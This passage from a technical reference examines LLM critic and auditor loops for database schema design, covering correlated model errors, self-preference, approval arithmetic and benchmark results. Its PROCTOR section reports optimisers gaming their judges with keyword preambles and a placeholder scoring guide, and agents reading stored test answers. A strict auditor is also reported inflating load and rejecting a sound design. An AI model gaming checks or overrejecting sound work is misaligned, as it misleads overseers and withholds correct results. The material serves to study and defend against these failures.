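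In the full prompt, the model had to answer yes or no first, and then explain and fix the code only if the answer was no. The result is therefore consistent with the case for putting reasons first, but it is evidence against asking a schema auditor for a verdict and a repair in the same reply.

Jin and Chen propose using the suggested repair as evidence. They run the original and repaired code against the same tests, including extra tests based on the requirement. A schema loop can check a contested finding the same way, by building the auditor's preferred schema, loading the same rows into it and the original, and comparing the results. If the original meets every expected result, the objection needs better evidence. For the shop's misplaced price, comparing order totals would be enough to decide whether the objection stands.

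Wang and Liu recorded how a strict auditor's errors can lead to the wrong verdict on a whole design. The auditor made a serious error in 10 of 45 trials, and nine of those 10 ended in the wrong verdict, accounting for half of the 18 wrong verdicts in the experiment. One task was to design a first version of a service that would handle about 500 requests per second on a tight budget. The architect's design passed an independent calculation of the resources it needed. The auditor then simulated 50,000 requests per second, found that the network couldn't carry them, and declared the project impossible.

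A follow-up required the auditor to support each criticism with the requirements, the resource limits or the calculation's output, but this didn't solve the problem. Correct verdicts rose from none in five runs to one in five, while runs with auditor errors rose from three to four. Five runs are too few to measure a change, but the transcripts show that the auditor erred by treating the real warnings it cited, such as a delay of 250 milliseconds, as fatal.

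The finding about city in the shop schema has the same flaw. Making the auditor quote a requirement exposes invented objections, but it can't stop the auditor from exaggerating a real observation.

Hard limits on the auditor's scope worked better. Wang and Liu barred it from simulating traffic beyond the stated load and from demanding more than the original task required. With these limits, GPT-4o's correct verdicts on four public design exercises rose from 9 to 12 out of 12. But all four were solvable, so an auditor that approved everything would also have scored 12. The experiment shows that limits can prevent false alarms, but not how many real defects a limited auditor would miss.

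A reasonable limit for schemas is that the auditor may test any sequence of events the requirements allow, such as a price change, but may not invent business rules or future volumes. Code can enforce part of this by downgrading any critical finding whose example rows don't produce a wrong result.

The tone of a finding can also do damage. Chang and Geng found that authoritative criticism made GPT-3.5 abandon correct answers 14.8% more often than polite criticism did, with no gain in accuracy. GPT-3.5 is an old and weak model, but a small refiner might react the same way. Stating the defect and the evidence in neutral language puts less pressure on the refiner to abandon a correct design.

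### What a reference answer changes

Some LLM judges agree with human experts almost as closely as the experts agree with each other. To validate the judge in DNBench, Koh and colleagues had three database experts and gpt-oss-20b score the same 50 outputs for the logic of the design and the quality of its explanation. They measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that gives large differences in score more weight than small ones. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce. The experts' agreement with each other was 0.896, and the model's agreement with the experts was 0.857.

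The difference of 0.039 was not statistically significant. With only 50 cases, though, the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.019 to 0.112, so the model could be as good as an expert or noticeably worse.

This judge's prompt also included the correct list of violated normal forms and a reference explanation of what was wrong and how to repair it, but not the reference DDL. The judge therefore mostly had to compare an output with a known answer, which a live auditor would not have.

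Another result from the same benchmark comes from a verifier that had no reference answer. Koh and colleagues rebuilt Miffie with Qwen3-30B as both generator and verifier. Among the schemas that went through all three rounds, those the verifier finally passed averaged 0.266 on DNBench's score and those it still rejected averaged 0.279, so its approval carried no useful information on these difficult cases. The verifier in MARS, which is ordinary code, did better. After two repairs, the schemas it passed averaged 0.48 and those it rejected averaged 0.36. The judge and the Miffie verifier were different models with different tasks, so the reference answer may not explain all of the difference between their results.

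In a live project, the client's old invoices and confirmed dependencies can partly fill this role, because the judge can compare the schema with something fixed.

### Judging only the disagreements

A judge that reads two complete designs has to find the differences before it can weigh them. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, separate finding the differences from weighing them. Their system, AgentAuditor, breaks several agents' solutions to a problem into steps and merges steps with the same meaning into a tree that branches where the solutions differ. At each branch, a judge sees the shared steps so far and the next few steps on each side, and picks the better-supported side.

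The method helped most where voting fails. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AgentAuditor found the right answer in 65% of the cases where the majority was wrong and a minority was right. A judge that read the complete solutions did so in 7%, and a majority vote scores zero on such cases by definition. When the majority was right, AgentAuditor kept the correct answer 97% of the time, compared with 90% for the other judge. It also used about 970 tokens per problem instead of 1,760, because it didn't have to read the complete solutions.

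AgentAuditor improved on majority voting by about 3 percentage points on average across four ways of organising the agents and four sets of problems. The experiments used small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. With the strongest model, the gain on GSM8K fell to less than one point because there were few errors left to correct. Some of the benefit may come from extra training that taught the judge not to follow the majority.

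Yang and colleagues ran their tests on mathematics and question answering, not databases, but schemas are easier to compare than chains of reasoning because code can do most of the comparison. Two architects draft the shop's schema separately, and a program lists the differences in tables, columns, keys and dependencies. If one draft has unit_price in Product and the other has it in OrderLine, the judge receives only that difference, with requirement 4 and the two sample rows. It doesn't need to read the Customer table, because the drafts agree on it. Differences that the requirements can't settle become questions for the client.

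The extra draft requires one more call, and the method works only where at least one draft is right. If both architects put the price in Product, the program reports no difference and the mistake never reaches the judge.

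## How a loop comes to confirm its own mistakes

An auditor can repeat the architect's mistake as easily as a second architect can. If the auditor also assumes that a product has one price, it will find the price in Product, as expected, and approve the draft. That approval is a self-confirming judgement, meaning that it rests on the same assumption or bias that produced the schema and so adds no evidence that the schema is right.

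A loop can approve a flawed schema in three ways. The auditor may misread the requirements just as the architect did. It may favour a draft because its own model wrote it, which is called self-preference. Or the refiner may learn over several rounds what the auditor approves of, whether or not the schema improves. These problems need different remedies. For example, hiding the draft's author from the auditor does not correct a misreading that the auditor and architect share.

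### The same mistake twice

Different language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. A more accurate auditor may therefore also make mistakes more like the architect's.

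Some wrong answers are plausible enough that many models choose them. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The dependency product_id → unit_price is this kind of mistake because it looks right for most shops.

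Unanimity is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports a starker case, in which models predicted the results of A/B tests, which compare two versions of a product on real users. Two judges agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than either agreed with the real results.

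None of these tasks involves design. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) comes closer, because its reviewers had to judge programs that rested on a wrong assumption. Ten models each reviewed 2,180 programs. Half were wrong, and each of these was paired with a correct program that the same author had written for the same request. Seven lenient reviewers, including four Claude models, accepted 77 to 95% of the wrong programs. The other three, including GPT-6 Astra, were stricter but rejected 41 to 58% of the correct programs. The reviewers told the two programs apart in 4 to 19% of the pairs, and no reviewer's rejection rate was more than 15 percentage points higher for wrong programs than for correct ones.

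These are recent models, so waiting for a better auditor is a poor plan. But the result depends on what the reviewers received, and an auditor given numbered requirements and sample rows may have more information to work with.

A model is also especially likely to accept its own errors. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six small open-weight models that answer questions about medical images. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh call that didn't say which model had produced the answer. The analysis adjusted for how lenient each model was as a judge and how convincing its errors were. All six still accepted their own errors more readily than those of other models, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A model that accepts half of the comparable errors made by others would accept about 70% of its own at the lowest ratio and about 90% at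 the highest.

Favouritism is an unlikely explanation, because the judges didn't know whose answers they were reading. A second experiment suggests a simpler one, that a model tends to make the same error when it processes the image again. When Jin and colleagues asked the models to answer again without seeing the original wrong answer, 79.0% of the new answers repeated the error or were compatible with it. An auditor that works out the shop's dependencies for itself could likewise arrive at one price per product again.

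### Self-preference and real quality

If a model judging schemas gives its own 8 out of 10 and another model's 6, it may be biased, or its own schema may be better. Measuring self-preference therefore requires some other estimate of quality, and researchers have used several.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, had three other models compare the same answers and treated their combined verdict as the gold judgement. Their measure, the DBG score, is a subtraction:

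DBG = share of comparisons in which the judge prefers its own answer − share in which the gold judgement prefers it

A positive score indicates self-preference. When compared with Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-72B underrated itself by 2.2 points, preferring its own answers in 52.3% of comparisons while the gold judgement preferred them in 54.5%. Without this correction, Qwen would have looked slightly biased towards itself, because Llama preferred Qwen's answers in 50.0% of comparisons.

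Small models showed the largest bias. The DBG score was 41.7 points for the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters and 2.1 points for the one with 14 billion. However, three models produced the gold judgement, and it matched human annotators on only 74 of 100 comparisons. A score of two points may therefore reflect errors in the gold judgement more than bias in the judge.

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, used human scores instead. Leaving out some adjustments for the judge's strictness and the quality being rated, their regression is:

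Judge's score = α + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the output) + λ (if a model from the same family wrote it)

Here γ is self-preference and λ is favouritism towards related models. With α = 0, β = 0.8 and γ = 0.25, the judge would give an output that people rate at 0.5 a score of 0.40 if an unrelated model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge wrote it. Across 5,364 outputs from nine models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own outputs and those of related models, while Llama 3 8B marked its own outputs down.

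The regression also fixes a weakness in earlier research. Spiliopoulou and colleagues point out that a 2024 framework by Xu and colleagues assumed that models and people distribute their ratings in the same way, so a judge that is generous to everyone can look as if it favours itself.

Results for newer models conflict. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two benchmark models had scored within a quarter of a point of each other on a ten-point scale. The more capable models were no less biased, and some were more so. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had ten models choose story elements from a shared list and then rate their own and one another's choices without knowing which model had made them. Seven gave their own choices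 higher average scores. But the average advantage was only 0.003 points on a seven-point scale after adjusting for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluding two judges whose ratings fell mostly on two neighbouring scores.

Style may explain part of the conflict. A judge can recognise its own wording in a written answer, but not in a choice from a fixed list. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, rewriting both models' answers in the same style cut the DBG score of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 points to 7.2. DDL in a standard layout leaves little room for style, so self-preference is probably a smaller problem in a schema loop than in essay marking, although nobody seems to have measured it in a schema loop.

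### What a label of authorship does

Authorship labels had a much clearer effect. Chae and colleagues told the judges that a set of story elements was either "your own selection" or the work of another language model, and sometimes the label was false. Judges scored the sets labelled as their own 0.29 to 0.57 points higher, depending on the criterion, and all ten judges showed this effect. The real author made almost no difference. With the label "your own selection", a judge's own sets averaged 4.92 and other models' sets 4.91. With the other label, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48.

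Many loops unintentionally tell the model that the schema is its own work. This happens when a prompt begins "Check your schema for errors", or when the audit runs in the same conversation as the draft, where the DDL appears as the model's earlier reply. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how often models overlook errors in their own output that they evidently know how to correct, because they do so when the same errors come from someone else. This blind spot averaged 64.5%, and was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model than most in the test.

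The neutral choice is to audit the schema in a new call that doesn't name its author. In the experiment by Chae and colleagues, the label "your own" raised scores and "another model" lowered them. Telling the auditor that a rival wrote the schema may therefore make it harsher. A harsher auditor may catch more defects but also raise more false alarms.

Judging each criterion separately also helps. It reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in tests by Yang, Hu and colleagues. A schema auditor can do this with little extra work by answering one question per requirement before it gives an overall verdict.

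Barring a model from judging its own work helps less than one might expect. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that judges give higher scores to models whose answers resemble their own. Kim and colleagues describe how this can happen without favouritism, when a judge marks a wrong answer as right because it would have given the same answer. Some apparent self-preference is therefore the same shared misreading, which changing the label won't remove.

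### Revisions that learn what the auditor likes

A refiner sees the auditor's objections and revises until they stop. The easiest way to stop them may not be to fix the schema.

In PROCTOR, the prompt-improving system described by Wahi, one of the judges compared an agent's explanations of faulty contract clauses with those of human reviewers and gave heavy weight to certain keywords. The part of the system that rewrites prompts responded by changing the agent's prompt so that every explanation opened with a fixed preamble full of those words. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, which looked like progress, but the agent became no better at finding defects.

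A schema loop could do the same with comments. If the auditor tends to approve columns whose comments cite a requirement, the refiner could leave unit_price in Product, write "requirement 4: agreed price" beside it, and get the auditor's approval. Stripping comments before the audit prevents this, but an auditor will have other biases that nobody has noticed.

The loop can also exploit a weakness outside the judge. In an early prototype, PROCTOR's optimiser replaced a judge's whole scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge's replies no longer contained scores, so the surrounding code filled in 3 out of 5 every time. This constant 3 happened to be closer to the human scores than the judge's real scores had been, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 and the loop promoted the placeholder as its best version of the guide.

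In another case, an import error had recorded some faulty contracts as compliant. The agent correctly reported that they lacked required tax clauses, but the judge marked this as a mistake. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which made the agent worse at its job. A false dependency can damage a schema in the same way, by making a correct column look like a violation that the refiner should remove.

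In a longer exchange, the refiner can learn more about what its critic will accept. PROCTOR allows up to three attempts at a patch, and the optimiser keeps a record of the Teacher's earlier objections. Wahi concedes that a patch accepted on the third attempt may be better, or may only be better at satisfying the Teacher. A builder can't withhold the findings from a schema refiner, which needs them to revise the schema. But the builder can give the last audit to a fresh call whose checklist and earlier findings the refiner has never seen.

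Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, similarly limit what an agent sees when it writes software. When a test fails, the agent learns which guarantee its code broke, what input broke it and what happened, but it never sees the test itself. The shop's refiner could learn that order 1 totals 24.00 instead of 20.00 without seeing the other expected totals. The files holding those totals also need protection. In some of Wahi's early runs, agents with file access found stored answers to a contract test and scored 100%, while the same agent setup scored 68.1% without access.

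A loop can also settle on a mistake without any gaming, because once an error is approved, there is no reason to change it. Jin and colleagues ran their image models through five rounds of answering and checking. Depending on the dataset, 66.9 to 96.0% of the answers that began wrong were still wrong and approved at the end, and only 1.5 to 5.9% ended right. Over the rounds, the share of these answers that the checker had wrongly accepted at least once grew by an average of 9 to 15 percentage points. These were small models on a difficult visual task, so the percentages won't carry over to schemas, but a schema loop can fail the same way if its auditor accepts a flawed first draft.

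### What an approval is worth

Some simple arithmetic shows how good an auditor has to be. The calculation is this reference's own, and its inputs are illustrative. Let p be the share of drafts that are defective, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. When the auditor rejects a defective schema, the refiner repairs it with probability r. When the auditor rejects a sound one, the refiner damages it with probability b. Then:

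Defective share after one round = p − pcr + (1 − p)fb

The term pcr counts the defects caught and repaired, and (1 − p)fb counts the sound schemas rejected and then spoiled. Take p = 0.4, r = 0.8, f = 0.3 and b = 0.2, and start with 1,000 drafts:

| | Catch rate 50% | Catch rate 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Defective drafts rejected | 200 of 400 | 40 of 400 |
| Sound drafts rejected | 180 of 600 | 180 of 600 |
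| Defective drafts repaired | 160 | 32 |
| Sound drafts damaged | 36 | 36 |
| Defective schemas after the round | 276 (27.6%) | 404 (40.4%) |
| Defective share of the drafts approved | 200 of 620 (32%) | 360 of 780 (46%) |
| Defective share of the drafts rejected | 200 of 380 (53%) | 40 of 220 (18%) |

With a catch rate of 50%, the round removes almost a third of the defects. At 10%, it adds a few, and the auditor's approval is misleading because 46% of approved drafts are defective, compared with 40% of all drafts and 18% of rejected ones.

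Approval is evidence of soundness only if c exceeds f. The auditor approves a share 1 − c of the defective drafts and 1 − f of the sound ones, so the approved group is cleaner than the original only when 1 − c is the smaller number. For the round as a whole to help, a different condition has to hold:

c > (1 − p)fb / (pr)

With these inputs the threshold is 11%, so an auditor that catches 20% of defects would fix slightly more defects than it introduced. Its approval would still be evidence that a defect is present.

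The threshold rises steeply as the architect improves. If only 10% of the drafts are defective and nothing else changes, the auditor has to catch more than 67% of them to avoid doing more harm than good, because there are many more sound schemas it could spoil. Coding experiments show the same pattern. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a review helped when GPT-5.5 had written the draft but not when Claude Opus 4.7 had, and the harmful reviews replaced working programs with failing ones. *TeamBench* (2026) found that edits by a verifying agent lowered scores by about 10 points on tasks where one agent working alone already did very well.

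The reviewers in the BOBA experiment had catch rates at most 15 points above their false-alarm rates. An auditor with a 15-point gap might catch 20% of defective schemas and reject 5% of sound ones. If 40% of the drafts were defective, 36% of the approved ones would still be defective, so approval would be only weak evidence that a schema is sound.

### Why later rounds add less

The formula covers one round, and applying it repeatedly would overstate how well the loop catches defects. It treats all defects as equally easy to catch, but those that survive an audit are disproportionately the ones this auditor tends to miss.

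Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, calculates how correlation between checks affects the reliability of answers that pass several in a row. In one example, half of the answers are right, each check wrongly accepts 30% of the wrong ones on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3. If the checks were independent, 99.8% of the answers that passed five of them would be right. With the correlation, 95.3% are right, so the error rate among accepted answers is about 20 times what it would be if the checks were independent.

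If there are defects that the auditor never catches, extra checks run into a ceiling. Write s for the share of defects in this blind spot, and suppose the auditor never rejects a sound schema. However many checks a schema passes, the probability that it is sound can't exceed:

(1 − p) / ((1 − p) + ps)

With p = 0.4 and s = 0.1, the ceiling is 94%. For the shop, a blind spot could be every schema that stores one price per product. Han tested the theory only on synthetic data, and real auditors also reject sound work. When they do, extra checks can, under the theory, make the accepted group worse, even if the first check improved it.

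The DNBench rerun of Miffie, which used one model in both roles, is an example with real schemas. After three rounds, the schemas that the verifier approved scored no better than those it rejected (0.2655 against 0.2785). Koh and colleagues also report that 1,436 of the 2,570 runs stopped after the first round, with schemas averaging 0.3826. Of the 847 runs that reached a third round, only 167 ended in approval.

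The small gap in favour of the rejected schemas could easily be due to chance. The higher score for first-round approvals may mean that the verifier could recognise good work at that stage, or only that those tables were easier.

The failure has another possible cause besides using one model in both roles. Miffie checks schemas only up to third normal form, while DNBench also includes BCNF violations, so the verifier can't reject a schema for those.

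### Changing the auditor

Using a checker from another model family is the usual way to reduce shared errors, and it helps. *SynthAVE* (2026) tested 21 judges, built from several models and prompts, on checking product data and found that the correlation between their errors averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models were biased towards accepting wrong solutions from themselves and their own family. Strong reasoning models gained the least from checking their own work and the most from a checker in another family.

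Errors can still overlap heavily between model families. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), forecasting errors by models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

An auditor from a different model family may also be worse at finding faults. Sion and April planted 46 faults in three small web services and compared several ways of testing for them. Verifiers from the same model as the builder, Claude Sonnet 5.5, detected 95.4% of the faults on average. A verifier from another provider, GPT-5.5, detected 85.1%, no more than the builder's own tests did. Because the experiment used only one pair of models, it can't separate the effect of independence from that of ability, and *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) acknowledges the same limit in its own comparison of reviewers. Developers should pick the auditor with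 the best catch and false-alarm rates on errors the architect makes, and if candidates are close, choose one from a different family than the architect.

The same experiment better supports using a fresh context. The successful verifier was the builder's own model in a new conversation, without the builder's reasoning or tests. It beat the builder's tests on 11 faults, did worse on one and tied on 34. For example, the builder had correctly linked certain payment records to a user rather than a single login session, but never wrote a test for this. When the researchers planted a fault that linked the records to a session instead, the builder's tests missed it every time.

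This is better evidence of protection against incomplete testing than against shared misreadings, because every program the builder wrote was correct. Hiding authorship and the architect's reasoning takes very little effort, and a builder should do both. Neither will stop a model from making the same wrong assumption again, which happened in the medical-image experiment when the models answered afresh.

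### Deriving the dependencies separately

In a stricter form of blind review, the auditor reads the requirements and writes its own list of dependencies before it sees the draft DDL. Code compares the auditor's list with the architect's.

Sion and April tried this order for software, with verifiers that wrote tests from the specification before seeing any code. This stage accounted for most of the faults they caught. In 91.1% of runs, the verifiers also found at least one question that the specification left open. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in one service. Verifiers that used the builder's model and started from the specification raised two of them in most runs. The builder never raised either, and neither did verifiers that saw the code from the start. But no verifier asked whether an administrator may read every user's documents, which the researchers had used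 as an example of an open point.

When the two lists agree, the builder learns little, since two models often make the same mistake. A disagreement is more useful because it gives the builder an assumption to test. Jin and colleagues use disagreements this way instead of counting the second answer as a vote. When two answers to an image question differ, their method finds the smallest visible feature that would decide between them. A fresh call then checks the image for that feature without seeing either answer, and the result determines which answer is kept. In a preliminary test, a check of this kind overturned 23.9% of the wrong answers the model had accepted and 12.1% of the right ones.

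Schemas are easier to test than medical images. If one list contains product_id → unit_price and the other doesn't, two orders with different prices for the same product would show that the dependency is false. Code can look for such a pair in the sample rows, and if it finds none, the question of whether the dependency holds goes to the client.

### Evidence from outside the loop

Data that no model in the loop produced can directly disprove an assumption the models share. Two old invoices with different prices for P7 refute the wrong design, even if the architect and auditor both believe it is right. The most direct evidence for this remedy comes from PROCTOR, where measured test results reversed six changes that the Teacher had approved. Cleverer voting is no substitute. In Kohli's panel experiment, established methods for weighting the judges recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost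 to the judges' shared errors, even when the methods had access to the correct answers.

Outside evidence needs checking too, as shown by the mislabelled contracts that led PROCTOR to delete its tax rules. Sion and April's own test program ran some tests incorrectly, so those tests failed on every program. This explained the failure of 282 of the 323 verifier tests they had counted as invalid. In one run, the builder rejected the false alarms, identified the cause and left its code unchanged. A schema loop has the same protection against a badly written test if its refiner may contest findings.

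A human check of the assumptions has the least experimental support. None of these experiments had a client review a schema's dependencies and then counted the errors the review prevented. Sion and April call for a study of whether better evidence leads people to better release decisions. The argument for a human check is still strong, because no change of model or prompt can supply a rule that only the client knows. The check also takes little effort, since the shop's list has only three dependencies.

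A builder with a limited budget should therefore start with the client's answers and one or two real cases with known results, then add a fresh, unlabelled audit call, which costs no more than an ordinary one. A second model family is worth paying for only after a test on the architect's own errors has shown that it catches defects the first misses.

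## Whether loops beat a single pass on schema tasks

Four published experiments compare a system of several model calls with a single pass on schema design or normalisation, and the larger system scored higher in all four. The leads range from one or two schemas in a small test set to double the single-pass score on 1,285 tables. But besides reviewing drafts, these systems divide the drafting into stages, use more detailed prompts or run checks in code, and any of these could produce a lead. Tests that remove only the critic are therefore more informative than the overall results. Miffie, the two-model normaliser, is the only system in which a model critic accounts for most of the gain.

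### How far ahead the full systems finished

Wang and colleagues tested SchemaAgent and several single-call prompts on the same requirement texts, using GPT-4o throughout. In the first version of their paper, from March 2025, SchemaAgent's schema matched the reference in every part in 7.78% of cases, compared with 6.67% for the best single-call prompt and 5.56% for a one-shot prompt.

Those percentages fit a test set of 90 schemas, on which the counts would be 7, 5 and 6. A lead that small is very weak evidence. If two equally good methods disagree on only two schemas, there is still a 50% chance that one of them wins both. Table F1, a less coarse measure that gives credit for partly correct schemas, rose from about 85% with the one-shot prompt to 89.06% with SchemaAgent.

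The hospital study by Félix and colleagues is smaller still, with each score averaged over only three schemas. GPT-5.1 scored 47.4% on the checklist with the one-shot prompt, 59.0% with step-by-step reasoning alone, and 65.4% with the verifier and correction calls added. Qwen-3 scored 47.4%, 50.0% and 52.6%, respectively. GPT-5.1's scores varied between the three schemas with a standard deviation of 10 to 16 points, so its six-point gain from the verifier could easily be chance.

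In 20 trials of Miffie by Jo and colleagues, GPT-4 without verification removed an average of 12.5 of the 15 planted defects (five per normal form). With o1-mini verifying and GPT-4 revising, the average rose to 13.95, leaving about 1 defect instead of 2.5. Verification removed 0.65 more defects in each of 1NF and 3NF, which is more than variation between runs can explain. The gain in 2NF was only 0.15, well within that variation. Most of these trials used a single advertising schema with seven tables, so repeating them shows how consistent Miffie is on that schema but very little about how it performs on others.

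In the largest experiment, Koh and colleagues tested MARS on DNBench's hardest setting, using Qwen3-30B for every method. MARS scored 0.499, compared with 0.248 for a single prompt and 0.288 for a rebuilt version of Miffie. Adding worked examples raised the single prompt to 0.293 and Miffie to 0.381 but made almost no difference to MARS, which scored 0.496. The single prompt with examples is the fairer baseline, and it reduces MARS's lead over a single pass from 0.25 to about 0.21. Repeated runs of each method varied by only about 3%, so luck doesn't explain a gap of that size.

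The result also holds across several models. Judging by the detailed scores, MARS raised Llama-3.3-70B from 0.207 to 0.494, Gemma-3-27B from 0.163 to 0.454 and Mixtral-8x7B from 0.116 to 0.410, all without worked examples.

### How much the critic contributed

MARS has the biggest lead, but its verifier is code, not a model. Koh and colleagues removed its parts one at a time:

| Version | DNBench score |
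|---|---|
| Single prompt | 0.248 |
| MARS without the evidence agent | 0.238 |
| MARS without the diagnosis agent | 0.346 |
| MARS without the verifier | 0.419 |
| Full MARS | 0.499 |

Without the verifier, and so without repairs, MARS keeps about two-thirds of its lead over the single prompt. That share comes from dividing the task into stages, and the other third comes from the coded checks and the repairs they trigger. But without the stage that extracts the dependencies first, the remaining stages score slightly below a single prompt, so dividing the task does not guarantee a gain.

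The Miffie rerun comes closest in that experiment to testing a model critic. It gained 0.040 over the single prompt without worked examples and 0.088 with them. The rerun used one model in both roles, so the original pairing might have done better. Self-review can also lower a weak model's score. On defective tables from BIRD, one of DNBench's two source collections, Mixtral-8x7B averaged 0.053 with a single prompt and 0.023 after reviewing its own work.

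SchemaAgent's critics made little difference. When Wang and colleagues switched off the error feedback between roles, whole-schema accuracy stayed at 7.78% and the table F1 fell from 89.06% to 88.19%. Most of the four-point lead over the one-shot prompt remained, so it must have come from something else, such as the staged drafting or the code tools for finding keys and splitting tables.

The best evidence for a model critic comes from Miffie's original experiment, which also tried each model as its own verifier:

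| Setup | 1NF | 2NF | 3NF | Total of 15 | Runs that removed every defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no verification | 4.10 | 4.10 | 4.30 | 12.50 | Not reported |
| GPT-4 drafts and verifies | 4.00 | 3.90 | 4.60 | 12.50 | 45% |
| o1-mini drafts and verifies | 4.90 | 3.35 | 4.80 | 13.05 | 57% |
| GPT-4 drafts, o1-mini verifies | 4.75 | 4.25 | 4.95 | 13.95 | 72% |

GPT-4 removed no more defects when it verified its own schemas than it did without verification. Verification helped only when o1-mini did it, which is consistent with o1-mini's better record at detecting defects.

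The percentages in the last column compare loops only with each other, because the paper gives no such figure for a single pass. They are consistent with 60 runs per setup, which would mean 43 successes for the mixed pair, 34 for o1-mini and 27 for GPT-4. On those counts, the mixed pair's lead over GPT-4 is unlikely to be due to chance, but its lead over o1-mini could be.

The baseline also varied between tests. When Jo and colleagues were choosing a drafting model, GPT-4 removed 13.35 of the 15 defects without a verifier, including more 2NF defects (4.70) than the finished loop did (4.25). In the later test without verification, it removed 12.50. The prompts may have differed. Even so, the same model's results on much the same task differed by 0.85 defects, which is more than half the 1.45-defect gain from verification.

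In the hospital study, GPT-5.1 met 14 more checklist items across the three schemas with the verifier than with the one-shot prompt. Reasoning step by step in one call, without a critic, accounted for nine of those 14.

### Which parts of a schema improved

Converting the hospital study's percentages back into counts shows where GPT-5.1's extra items came from:

| Part of the checklist | Items | One-shot | Step by step | With verifier |
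|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 15 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Correctness | 18 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Clarity | 15 | 11 | 13 | 14 |
| Simplicity | 15 | 11 | 13 | 13 |
| Flexibility | 9 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| Implementability | 6 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 78 | 37 | 46 | 51 |

Correctness more than doubled, a useful result if it holds on more than three schemas. Completeness started and ended at five of the 15 items, even though coverage of every entity was one of the verifier's six criteria.

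Qwen-3's verifier improved the substance of the design even less. It added two items for clarity and one for simplicity, lost one for flexibility, and left correctness at 8 of 18 and completeness at zero. The requirements included separate licence numbers for physicians and nurses, but in one verified design Qwen-3 put both professions into a single employee table and lost that distinction.

Another of Qwen-3's errors resembles the shop's misplaced price. The hospital lends each numbered card to many visitors over time, and the security team needs to look up past visits, but the model linked each card to a single visitor. As with the price of P7, the error doesn't show until the value changes, in this case when the card is lent to someone else.

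MARS raised Qwen3-30B's score on defective tables from 0.17 with a single prompt to 0.38, and on tables that were already sound from 0.57 to 0.96. These are averages of the detailed scores Koh and colleagues published. Sound tables make up a fifth of the test but supplied nearly a third of the gain, mostly because MARS split only 4.7% of them, while the single prompt split 57.0%. The drawback of splitting less often is that MARS also left 37.1% of defective tables unsplit.

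This also makes MARS's most impressive component score harder to interpret. Its outputs had a lossless join 89% of the time, compared with 48% for the single prompt. An unsplit table can't lose information in a join, so every missed defect counts as a success on this measure. If all the unsplit tables passed, about 78% of the tables that MARS split were lossless, compared with about 43% of those that the single prompt split. MARS is still well ahead, but it may have split easier tables, because it splits only where it has found a dependency that justifies a split.

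Whether the trade is worth making depends on how many of the builder's tables are defective. Take the rates without worked examples:

| | Splits a sound table | Leaves a defective table whole |
|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 60.3% | 0.9% |
| Miffie | 56.0% | 2.4% |
| MARS | 4.7% | 39.1% |

If d is the share of defective tables, MARS makes fewer wrong decisions about whether to split when:

0.391d + 0.047(1 − d) < 0.009d + 0.603(1 − d)

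MARS makes more correct decisions than the single prompt when d, the share of tables that need work, is below about 59%. A competent architect's draft should be well under that, so MARS's cautious approach suits a loop that reviews new designs. For someone breaking up old spreadsheets, where almost every table needs work, the single prompt would make more correct decisions but produce worse splits.

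Miffie with worked examples falls in between. It split 20.2% of the sound tables, compared with 53.7% for the single prompt with examples, and missed only 3.6% of the defective ones. A model critic can evidently reduce unnecessary splits, at least when the prompts include examples. Miffie still scored well below MARS on DNBench because many of its splits were poor.

### What the same money would have bought

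None of the four experiments gave the single pass the same budget as the larger system. With GPT-4o, SchemaAgent cost $0.057, four times the $0.0143 for a one-shot prompt with step-by-step reasoning. In the hospital study, GPT-5.1 cost $0.032 per schema with the one-shot prompt, $0.089 with step-by-step reasoning and $0.235 with the verifier, 7.3 times the one-shot cost. MARS makes about five model calls per table instead of one. Jo and colleagues report prompt lengths for Miffie but not the total cost of a run.

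Instead of using five calls on a loop, a builder could ask for five separate drafts, run the same coded checks on each and keep the best. MARS's verifier could have picked the best of five single-prompt drafts in this way. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that some of MARS's lead comes from having more attempts.

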